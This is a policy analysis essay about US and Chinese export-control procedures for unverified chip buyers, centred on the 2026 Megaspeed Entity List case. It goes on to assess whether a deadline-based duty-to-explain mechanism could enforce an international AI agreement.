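Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices. Because Megaspeed chose the firm and is paying it, the census won't be as persuasive as a government inspection. It could still be good evidence if the firm opens every crate, records every chip's serial number and compares the numbers with Nvidia's and the server manufacturers' own lists, which Megaspeed cannot alter. If every chip sold to Megaspeed turned up in its data centres, it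 would be much harder to believe that the company had sent large numbers of them to China.

A census in late 2026 can't show who was using the chips in 2025 and is only indirect evidence of where they were then, so the law firm would also need records from the whole period. Megaspeed might choose not to publish an embarrassing result. BIS filed its rule 11 days after CNA's report.

### Seven companies on the Entity List

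In the rule, BIS cites the "significant risk" of the seven companies "being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS does not claim to have proved that any diversion took place. BIS also doesn't identify the chips or their suspected recipients.

The seven are Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore; Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia; a company in Thailand with Megaspeed in its name; and PT Megaspeed International. Bot Mutiny places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reports that Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the seven as Malaysian. The company is probably Indonesian, since Faisal includes Indonesia among the seven firms' countries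 and "PT" is the usual Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

BIS had a practical reason to name each company separately, because its rule on majority-owned subsidiaries is still suspended. Without its own entry, Speedmatrix could have kept ordering after BIS listed its parent. BIS also gave "7Road International" as another name for both the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies, which makes it harder for them to order under that name.

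Apex belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. The courts offer little help, as the Changji Esquel case showed. A request for removal would also be hard to write, because BIS hasn't said publicly which shipment or customer made Apex a risk. Apex could document many legitimate transactions without addressing the one that concerned officials.

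The evidence for the risk finding could come from the June check, sales records or intelligence. Inquisitr cites a CNBC report that US intelligence had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. CBS News described this only as a suspicion, and China has denied that she spied for it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, so even if the report is accurate, it would be weaker evidence about how the company was operating in November 2026.

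#### What happens to the chips already there

The seven companies now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The Entity List entries do not take away chips the companies already own, or stop those chips from training models for customers in China if any were doing so on 22 November. To stop that, BIS has to rely on other rules, including the remote-access controls that took effect four days before it filed the listing.

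Malaysia's response may have a more immediate effect. Faisal reports that the country's investment agency will advise all data centre operators there not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If the operators follow this advice, the companies will have to turn off or move any servers they keep in those data centres. Servers are harder to inspect in transit than in a rack, so Malaysian officials should record their serial numbers before anyone moves them.

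After the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations into Megaspeed and discussions with American authorities were continuing. He added that he did not want companies to use Singapore as "a conduit" around US export controls.

### The seventeen months

About 17 months passed between the check and the listing. Critics blame the Commerce Department, and the advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *TIMELINE*, accuses the department of having "mishandled" the affair. The criminal investigation is the most obvious innocent explanation for the delay, because a public listing warns suspects and their customers, and giving a reason for it may require BIS to reveal something about its evidence.

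This explanation is weaker than it looks because Megaspeed already knew about the US government's interest. Agents had visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Some of its customers and intermediaries may not have known, so there could still have been something to protect, but it is hard to see why that would take 17 months.

BIS also didn't have to wait for the criminal case to end before listing Megaspeed. On 16 November the departments still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", and Bot Mutiny found no reports that Megaspeed had been charged by the time BIS listed it a week later. Prosecutors may have just finished a step that required secrecy, but the departments haven't said so.

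BIS could also have stopped most new sales without a public listing by informing Nvidia and the main server manufacturers in the summer of 2025 that sales to Megaspeed needed a licence. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters from Commerce that would show what it told Nvidia. If one of those letters required a licence for sales to Megaspeed, the delay would look much less like inaction.

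The visible change in November 2026 was the publicity. The departments said they were commenting because Megaspeed had attracted "significant public attention in the last week", and BIS filed the listing seven days later. Publicity probably sped up the decision, but the process could have begun before the news broke, because a listing has to go through the End-User Review Committee.

The general pause in Entity List additions earlier in 2026 may also have contributed to the delay in Megaspeed's case. If so, special treatment for an Nvidia customer would explain less of the delay.

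Departments other than Commerce could also start the process. If State, Defense and Energy had all wanted to list Megaspeed in 2025, they could have outvoted Commerce, but they would have needed to see the evidence first. They may have depended on BIS's analysts to bring them the case.

How much harm the delay did depends on what Megaspeed received during it. An earlier listing would have stopped few new chips if Nvidia's block worked and the server manufacturers followed it, but it could have stopped many if the manufacturers kept shipping. The manufacturers' sales records should show which happened, and would be more useful than further testimony about which month Nvidia updated its list.

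### Nvidia's contacts with BIS

Nvidia was a source of evidence in the investigation and had a commercial interest in the result. Its general counsel, Teter, learned that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met a lawyer for Megaspeed about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and then, in 2025, to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Megaspeed.

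Kessler directed Teter to enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation. A supplier has a legitimate reason to ask, because it must decide whether to keep selling to the customer. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter also shared his BIS conversations with Megaspeed's lawyer. The officials' refusal may have meant that he had little to pass on. If they had told him more, Megaspeed could have learned about the investigation through its supplier.

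Jensen Huang also had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, and he testified that nobody knew about it when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". But Teter also testified that he told Jensen Huang about the block "right away" and that he accepted it. Jensen Huang says he learned of the block much later. In both accounts, the relationship didn't prevent the block, though it could have affected how closely Nvidia examined Megaspeed beforehand.

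YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) makes a more serious allegation about BIS. It reports that Commerce investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler after Nvidia's lawyer called him, and that Commerce hasn't said who gave the order. Teter's testimony supports the claim that the lawyer called, but not the claim that contact was restricted. Investigators should be able to ask a supplier for sales records without permission from an official whom the supplier can phone, even though an agency might route contact with an important company through its head to avoid sending mixed messages.

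Kessler also relied on Teter for help with other policy. In early 2026 he sent Teter draft security conditions for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Teter collected edits from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and at Kessler's request joined a call with other US agencies to present their position, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That November, BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, so the contact evidently didn't protect every company involved. Kessler was seeking Nvidia's help with sales to China while his agency had an unresolved case against an Nvidia customer, though this doesn't establish that he delayed the Megaspeed listing.

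## Whether the mechanism could work in an international AI agreement

BIS took 17 months to list Megaspeed, although it could have restricted the company's supplies with a letter to Nvidia. An international agreement would have to deal with unexplained gaps with less power than BIS has, since some members would make their own chips and all of them would be inspecting each other. The argument for copying the US system anyway has five premises:

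1. Inspectors will find anomalies that nobody can explain on the spot, and a request with a deadline stops a party from putting off its answer forever.
2. The parties need an intermediate status for a site that hasn't explained itself, because otherwise they must either accuse it or ignore it.
3. Consequences that start small and grow are more credible than a single large penalty, because governments are more willing to use them.
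4. A party that can end the consequences by passing a check has a reason to allow one, even after it has missed the deadline.
5. None of this depends on one government running the procedure, so an international body or two rival governments could run it too.

There is decent evidence that deadlines help. China allowed dozens of checks within months of BIS setting deadlines, though other causes probably contributed. But somebody has to notice when a deadline passes, and BIS often failed to notice.

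An intermediate status is also hard to do without, since inspectors under an AI agreement would probably have many unverified cases, as BIS does.

Graded consequences can deter better than a single severe one because the other side is more likely to believe that a government will impose a smaller penalty. Suppose a government could respond to missing chips by leaving the agreement, which would do the other side 100 units of harm, or by halting chip deliveries for six months, which would do it 5. If the other side sees a 2 per cent chance that the government would leave, the expected harm from that threat is 2 units. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of a halt, the expected harm is 4 units, so the threat of a halt deters more.

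Verification works as a way out of restrictions if passing the check ends them. That is normally true of the Unverified List and much less true of the Entity List.

The whole argument therefore depends mainly on whether the procedure would still work without the US government in charge.

### What depends on American power

The United States and its companies supply the goods. BIS writes the rules, judges the buyer's answer and can stop further supply. It doesn't have to negotiate the standard of proof with the buyer's government or persuade a neutral panel. Cutting off a buyer costs American sellers some revenue, but it requires neither force nor the buyer's cooperation.

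Withholding chips gives a country much less power over countries that make their own. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and replaces a quarter of them each year. If it imports them all, a six-month halt in deliveries deprives it of 12,500 chips. If it makes four fifths of them at home, it loses 2,500, and if it makes them all, it loses none. China is somewhere in between. It makes AI chips, but the scale of smuggling suggests that its companies still badly want American ones.

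The parties could still withhold other things. They could suspend a right that the agreement grants, such as permission to run a large data centre. They could also restrict trade in other goods or stop observing their own limits.

Refusing inspections in return is often a bad response to a refused inspection, though it is the most obvious one. If China refuses American inspectors and the United States then refuses Chinese ones, both governments know less. It would be better to suspend something that doesn't reduce what inspectors can see.

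Most countries don't make AI chips, and the US mechanism could apply to them with few changes. A group of supplier countries could tell a data centre in Malaysia to explain a gap or lose its next delivery, much as BIS can now. The mechanism would be harder to use in an agreement that has to bind the suppliers themselves.

### China's watch list

China already has a system close to the US one. Its regulation on exports of dual-use goods took effect on 1 December 2024, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). Under Article 26, the commerce ministry may put foreign importers or end users on a watch list if it can't verify who is using the goods or for what because they failed to cooperate with verification or to supply documents by a deadline. *China Released the First Comprehensive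 Dual-use Items Export Control Regulations* (2024), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, compares the watch list's function to that of the Unverified List.

| | US Unverified List | Chinese watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | BIS can't complete a check, for reasons outside US control | The foreign party doesn't cooperate or send documents in time, so the ministry can't verify it |
| Controlled goods | Exporter can't use licence exceptions | Exporter can't use general licences or simplified registration, and must apply for each shipment with a risk assessment |
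| Uncontrolled goods | Listed party signs a UVL statement | No restriction |
| Way out | BIS verifies the party | The party cooperates, and the ministry may remove it after verification |

On paper the Chinese ground is narrower, because it requires a failure by the foreign party and the US one doesn't.

But the consequences may be harsher than they look. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide on a licence, but that limit doesn't apply when the buyer is on the watch list. It could leave an application unanswered for a year, which for the buyer would be much the same as a ban.

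The ministry can also put parties on a harsher control list and prohibit sales of dual-use goods to them altogether. CMS's *China Issues New Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items*, a law firm's summary, describes the watch list as a precaution before that step. The regulation lets the ministry move a party from the watch list to the control list if, for example, the party may endanger national security. It sets no second deadline like BIS's 60 days, and the ministry can decide without a vote by other departments.

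#### How China used it in 2026

China first used the watch list on 24 February 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Bars ‘Dual-Use’ Exports to 20 Japanese Entities Over ‘Remilitarization’ Concerns*. That day the commerce ministry put 20 Japanese organisations on the watch list and another 20 on the control list (MOFCOM, 2026). The watch list included the car and aircraft maker Subaru and the Institute of Science Tokyo, a university named in MLex's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export-control watch list, Mofcom says* (2026). The control list included Japan's space agency and its National Defense Academy, according to the announcements translated in Geopolitechs' *China sanctions 50 Japanese companies*.

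On 29 June MOFCOM added 20 more Japanese organisations to each list. It said that it could not verify the end users and end uses of the 20 on the watch list, which included the engineering company Mitsui E&S.

These listings probably did not come from a neutral checking programme. Ordinary checks would be unlikely to produce exactly 20 unverifiable organisations from one country on one day and exactly 20 more four months later. In February the ministry also said its purpose was to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and its possession of nuclear weapons. Jiang and Xiong (2026), in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, discuss the February lists alongside a January order that had already restricted dual-use exports for Japanese military purposes.

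The ministry did not mention any request that Subaru or the others had failed to answer, though it may have sent requests privately. If it didn't, it used the status without first making the request that is supposed to justify it.

Chinese officials could fairly reply that BIS also included universities when it listed 33 Chinese parties on a single day in 2022, and that it also gave one general reason for all of them. BIS later used such listings to put pressure on China's government. Ji Wenhua, a Chinese law professor quoted by Yicai Global, cites the removal procedure as a sign that the Chinese system respects the rule of law.

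But a company on the Unverified List had a way off it, which a company on China's watch list may lack. BIS wanted China to allow checks, and a company could leave the list once a check took place. Subaru can document every Chinese component it has bought, but that won't change Japan's defence policy. If that policy is the real reason for the listing, the documents won't get Subaru removed. In a guide to China's controls, the company TIMEWELL counted 40 Japanese organisations on the watch list and found no announcement of any removal.

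China's list shows that another large bureaucracy can copy the US approach, and that a government can use the label "unverified" to punish a rival. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to assume that each side might do this to the other.

#### Permission to be inspected

The same regulation could keep inspectors out of a Chinese data centre. Article 38 forbids Chinese companies and citizens to accept an export-control visit from a foreign government without the ministry's consent. A Chinese manager who lets an American officer in to clear the company's name could therefore be breaking Chinese law. In serious cases the fine runs from 500,000 to 3 million yuan, or roughly $74,000 to $440,000.

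An agreement could solve this by having each government consent to inspections in advance. Otherwise, the company's deadline to explain would run while the company waited for a ministry to reply, as happened in 2022.

### What the proposals for AI agreements contain

Researchers have written a good deal about how inspectors could detect a breach of an AI agreement, but much less about what should happen when they find something odd. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both leave most forms of enforcement out of scope.

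Harack and colleagues explain that anomalies matter so much because a country can easily show that it has a data centre but can hardly prove that it has no secret one. Inspectors therefore start from what the country has declared and look for inconsistencies. The world's supply of chips is finite, so each chip a country can account for leaves fewer that could be used for something forbidden. An unexplained gap weakens that reassurance, even if the missing chips were simply scrapped.

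They don't propose a fixed level of certainty. In their example, a perfect system covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware, and they conclude that whether leaving out the other 20 per cent is acceptable depends on the political reasons for the agreement. That is probably right, but it leaves negotiators to decide what counts as a good explanation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to a duty to explain. In a short appendix on ambiguous findings, they list five responses, in increasing order of severity:

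- The inspecting side asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms-control treaties.
- It investigates the suspicious site more closely than it could afford to investigate every site.
- It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the other side's code.
- It demands that some or all of the other side's AI data centres switch off while it investigates.
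- The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a country from committing a large violation through many small ambiguous ones. A closer investigation also takes up the inspected side's time and effort, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. The appendix doesn't set deadlines or a standard for a satisfactory answer, so it is closer to a list of possible responses than a procedure.

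Baker and colleagues also offer two ways to treat a party that won't cooperate. The other parties can presume that it has committed the underlying violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make non-cooperation itself a violation. The second is safer because it doesn't require anyone to guess what the party is hiding.

#### Who decides under MIRI's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement.

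Within 120 days, each party would have to gather every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. A technical body could demand chain-of-custody records whenever chips move. If the body could not get enough assurance about how some hardware was being used, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

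That last rule works much like unverified status, except that it applies to machines and takes effect without a finding that anyone cheated. It also doesn't require anyone to withhold supply.

The mechanism's weak point is who would make the decisions. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the draft's Executive Council. The council would need consensus for any proactive decision, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. If chips went missing in Texas, the US government could apparently veto the order to switch off the remaining ones. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting the two countries verify and enforce compliance in parallel, but each country would then be judging disputes in which it is a party.

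#### Why they look to nuclear inspectors

None of these proposals appears to use end-use checks or the Unverified List as a model for handling anomalies. They mostly draw on arms control and on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the IAEA's tools in detail.

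Papers on international AI agreements do discuss export controls, but for other purposes. Scher and colleagues would use them to keep chips away from countries outside the agreement, and they cite US rules on sharing technology with foreigners as a precedent for restricting research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions strong export controls as a possible reason the United States might not need an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification could one day replace some of the broad US restrictions on chip exports.

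The preference for nuclear models makes sense, since IAEA inspectors deal with governments and BIS deals mainly with companies. But BIS has more experience tracing mass-produced goods through thousands of private buyers, resellers and repair shops, and AI chips move in much the same way.

### 9,400 chips out of 10,000

Suppose a country has declared 10,000 H100s at one data centre. Inspectors from an international technical body spend several days reading serial numbers and find 9,400.

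Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the missing 600 would need just under three weeks to reach 10²⁴, the most that their draft allows for a training run. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, the chips would need about seven weeks. In either case, a cheat could finish the run and put the chips back within BIS's two 60-day periods.

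The hypothetical agreement therefore uses shorter periods:

| Day | Step | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors report the gap and ask for an explanation | Inspectors | No chips may leave the site |
| 7 | Explanation and documents are due | Technical body | It closes the case if it can confirm the explanation |
| 14 | Follow-up visit is due | Technical body | If the gap remains, the site becomes "unverified" and must switch off 600 of its other chips |
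| 44 | Review | Panel of three | If the gap still remains, the site must switch off 1,200 |

Each side names one member of the panel, and they take the third from a list that both approved before the dispute. The shutdowns are automatic unless the panel stops them, so neither government can veto them. World Trade Organization members solved a similar problem by adopting dispute rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. That worked until the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges. A government could paralyse this panel in the same way, so the shutdown should continue if the panel has no members.

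Switching off 600 chips removes as much computing power as the missing chips could provide. The missing chips could still be used for forbidden training elsewhere. But inspectors can easily see whether the site has complied, and a country that refuses is openly breaching the agreement, whereas the missing chips alone left it unclear whether there was a breach.

#### The chips are away for repair

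The operator says 600 chips failed over the past year and went back to the manufacturer. It hands over a list of serial numbers, courier receipts and repair forms.

The technical body judges this reply. It should accept the explanation for each chip whose serial number appears in records that the operator didn't create, and it should inspect a random sample of the chips, or their remains, at the repair centre. The manufacturer's records are much weaker evidence if the manufacturer belongs to the same state as the data centre, because one ministry could instruct both to produce the same list.

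If all 600 match, the case closes before day 14 and the technical body updates the register. If 570 match, the operator still has to explain the other 30. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when an operator replaces failed hardware, so a sensible agreement would also require notice before chips leave for repair.

#### The records are missing

Now suppose the manager says that a contractor scrapped 600 broken chips during a move between buildings and that nobody kept the paperwork.

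The technical body only has to decide whether it can confirm where the chips went, not whether the manager is lying. It can't confirm this, so the site becomes unverified and switches off 600 chips. The manager can still look for other evidence, such as the contractor's bank payments, photographs of the move or a fall in electricity use on the right date.

If no such evidence exists, an honest operator might never be able to account for the missing chips. The agreement could let operators write off a small number each year, say half a per cent of a site's declared chips. For this site that is 50 chips a year, so the operator would need 12 years to clear the gap. A much larger allowance would let a cheat divert a useful number of chips every year and report them as lost. The panel could allow a larger write-off if the chips disappeared before the agreement required records.

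#### Nobody may enter the hall

The operator says that the 600 chips are in a locked hall where the defence ministry works, and guards turn the inspectors away.

The inspectors can report the refusal as a fact. The panel then judges whether the country has offered another way of answering the question by day 14. The country might allow an escorted count with screens over everything except the serial numbers, or let inspectors measure the electricity going into the hall. Harack (2026) argues more generally in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets.

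The panel should not assume that a refusal means the hall contains a forbidden project, because the refusal may be meant to protect a different secret. Harack and colleagues cite research on Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies.

A country that refuses a visit has broken its duty to allow access, and the site becomes unverified. Under the US system, a Chinese company can say that its government won't let the visitors in. A country can't use that excuse here, because its government is the party that promised access. The penalty for refusing should be at least as severe as the penalty for missing records. Otherwise, operators with missing records would refuse visits.

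Governments could also abuse these requests. Harack and colleagues warn that a state may demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a site of its choosing, for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A gap of 600 serial numbers is a good reason to enter this hall, but not the defence ministry.

#### The chips are in another city

Finally, suppose the operator admits that it moved the 600 chips to a site 300 kilometres away without telling anyone. Inspectors go there and find the chips.

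If the agreement requires owners to declare every large cluster, this is a proven breach, and the panel no longer needs an intermediate status. It has to decide how serious the breach was, based on what the chips were running, whether the operator admitted the move before the inspectors learned of it, and whether anybody falsified a record. If the work was permitted, the panel might have the operator declare the new site and switch off 600 chips for three months. If the logs show a forbidden training run, the case goes to the two governments.

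Under the three-month penalty, an operator loses 1,800 chip-months, equivalent to the use of 1,800 chips for one month. An operator that stays silent loses the use of 600 chips in the first month and 1,200 in the second, which adds up to the same amount. Its losses then continue, so after two months it loses more by staying silent than by telling the truth.

As a result, an honest operator who has lost the paperwork can face a heavier penalty than a dishonest one who confesses to moving the chips. The write-off reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it. An agreement has to accept some unfairness, because treating missing records more lightly would give dishonest operators a reason to lose them deliberately.

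All four replies also assume that the country declared the 600 chips. If it had declared only 9,400, the inspectors would have found what they expected. A duty to explain gives every country a reason to under-declare, so the register needs a check against independent production and sales records. American officials can get those records for Nvidia chips in Malaysia. For chips made in a Chinese factory and used in a Chinese data centre, inspectors would have to monitor the factory.

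### The best case for the analogy

Defenders can point out that the United States and China already accept most of the procedure. Both governments expect foreign buyers to account for controlled goods, restrict buyers they can't verify, and let buyers get those restrictions lifted by cooperating. Each has officials who do this work every day. Negotiators would be extending a familiar practice, which is easier than inventing one.

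A defender would add that BIS needs only something that the other party wants and that BIS can interrupt, which doesn't have to be supply. A right to run chips could serve the same purpose. It may be a better tool, since a shutdown affects chips already installed, while an export ban affects only future ones. The two governments would also deal with each other over many years. Harack and colleagues explain that cooperation is easier to sustain when each side expects to meet the other often and can detect cheating quickly.

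The alternatives to an agreed procedure are also worse than they look, because governments will find unexplained gaps with or without one. Without a procedure, an American president who hears that 600 chips are missing in China has to choose between doing nothing and accusing a nuclear power of cheating, probably with divided advisers and very little time.

### The best case against it

Sceptics would say that an international agreement could copy the procedure for end-use checks but not the incentive to comply. A Malaysian data centre answers BIS because it needs the next shipment. China's government would answer an international panel only if it wanted to, and it could switch the 600 chips back on as soon as the inspectors became inconvenient. Threatening to withdraw a country's right to run a data centre works only if the country would obey an order to turn it off.

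Sceptics can also cite the record of the national systems. BIS has the advantages an international body would lack, yet it left most unverified parties off its public list, lost track of overdue checks and did not change the list for more than a year. China used its own list against 40 organisations in a country whose defence policy it opposed. These results were uneven even though a single government had full control, so two governments that share control and distrust each other will probably do worse.

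An "unverified" label that a company can tolerate would be politically unacceptable to a country. When BIS lists a contractor in Penang, the contractor can respond through its lawyer. If an international body called the largest data centre in the United States unverified because of a clerical error, and engineers had to switch off chips as a result, members of Congress would demand an explanation. China's leaders would face similar pressure. Both governments might then press the inspectors not to find gaps.

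This last objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if everyone is honest. Calling a single site unverified is less provocative than calling a whole country unverified. If many sites routinely became unverified for a week or two each year, the label would be less alarming, but it might also be easier to ignore.

### Conditions for transfer

The precedent is strongest for an agreement in which a few countries supply chips and the rest buy them. To work between the suppliers too, the procedure would need to meet several further conditions:

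1. Each party must have something at stake that stops automatically. If it takes a fresh political decision to impose the first consequence, the accused government will use the delay or its veto.
2. The deadline must be shorter than the time in which the missing chips could do serious harm. For 600 H100s that means weeks, and a larger gap would need a faster response.
3. Parties must know in advance which records to keep, and at least one important record must come from somebody the operator and its government don't control.
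4. Each government must consent to inspections before any dispute begins, including inspections of private companies and some substitute for access to military sites.
5. Losing records or refusing entry must cost at least as much, over time, as admitting a minor breach.
6. The inspectors must lift the restrictions once a site passes. Both BIS and the Chinese ministry have kept some discretion over removal, which would be dangerous between rivals.
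7. The notice must identify the serial numbers in question and the evidence that would settle the matter.

The last condition would take little effort to meet and would do a lot to prevent retaliation. A government that wanted to punish Subaru could still claim that Subaru was unverified, but it would have to name the shipment it couldn't trace and the document it wanted. Subaru could then produce the document in public.
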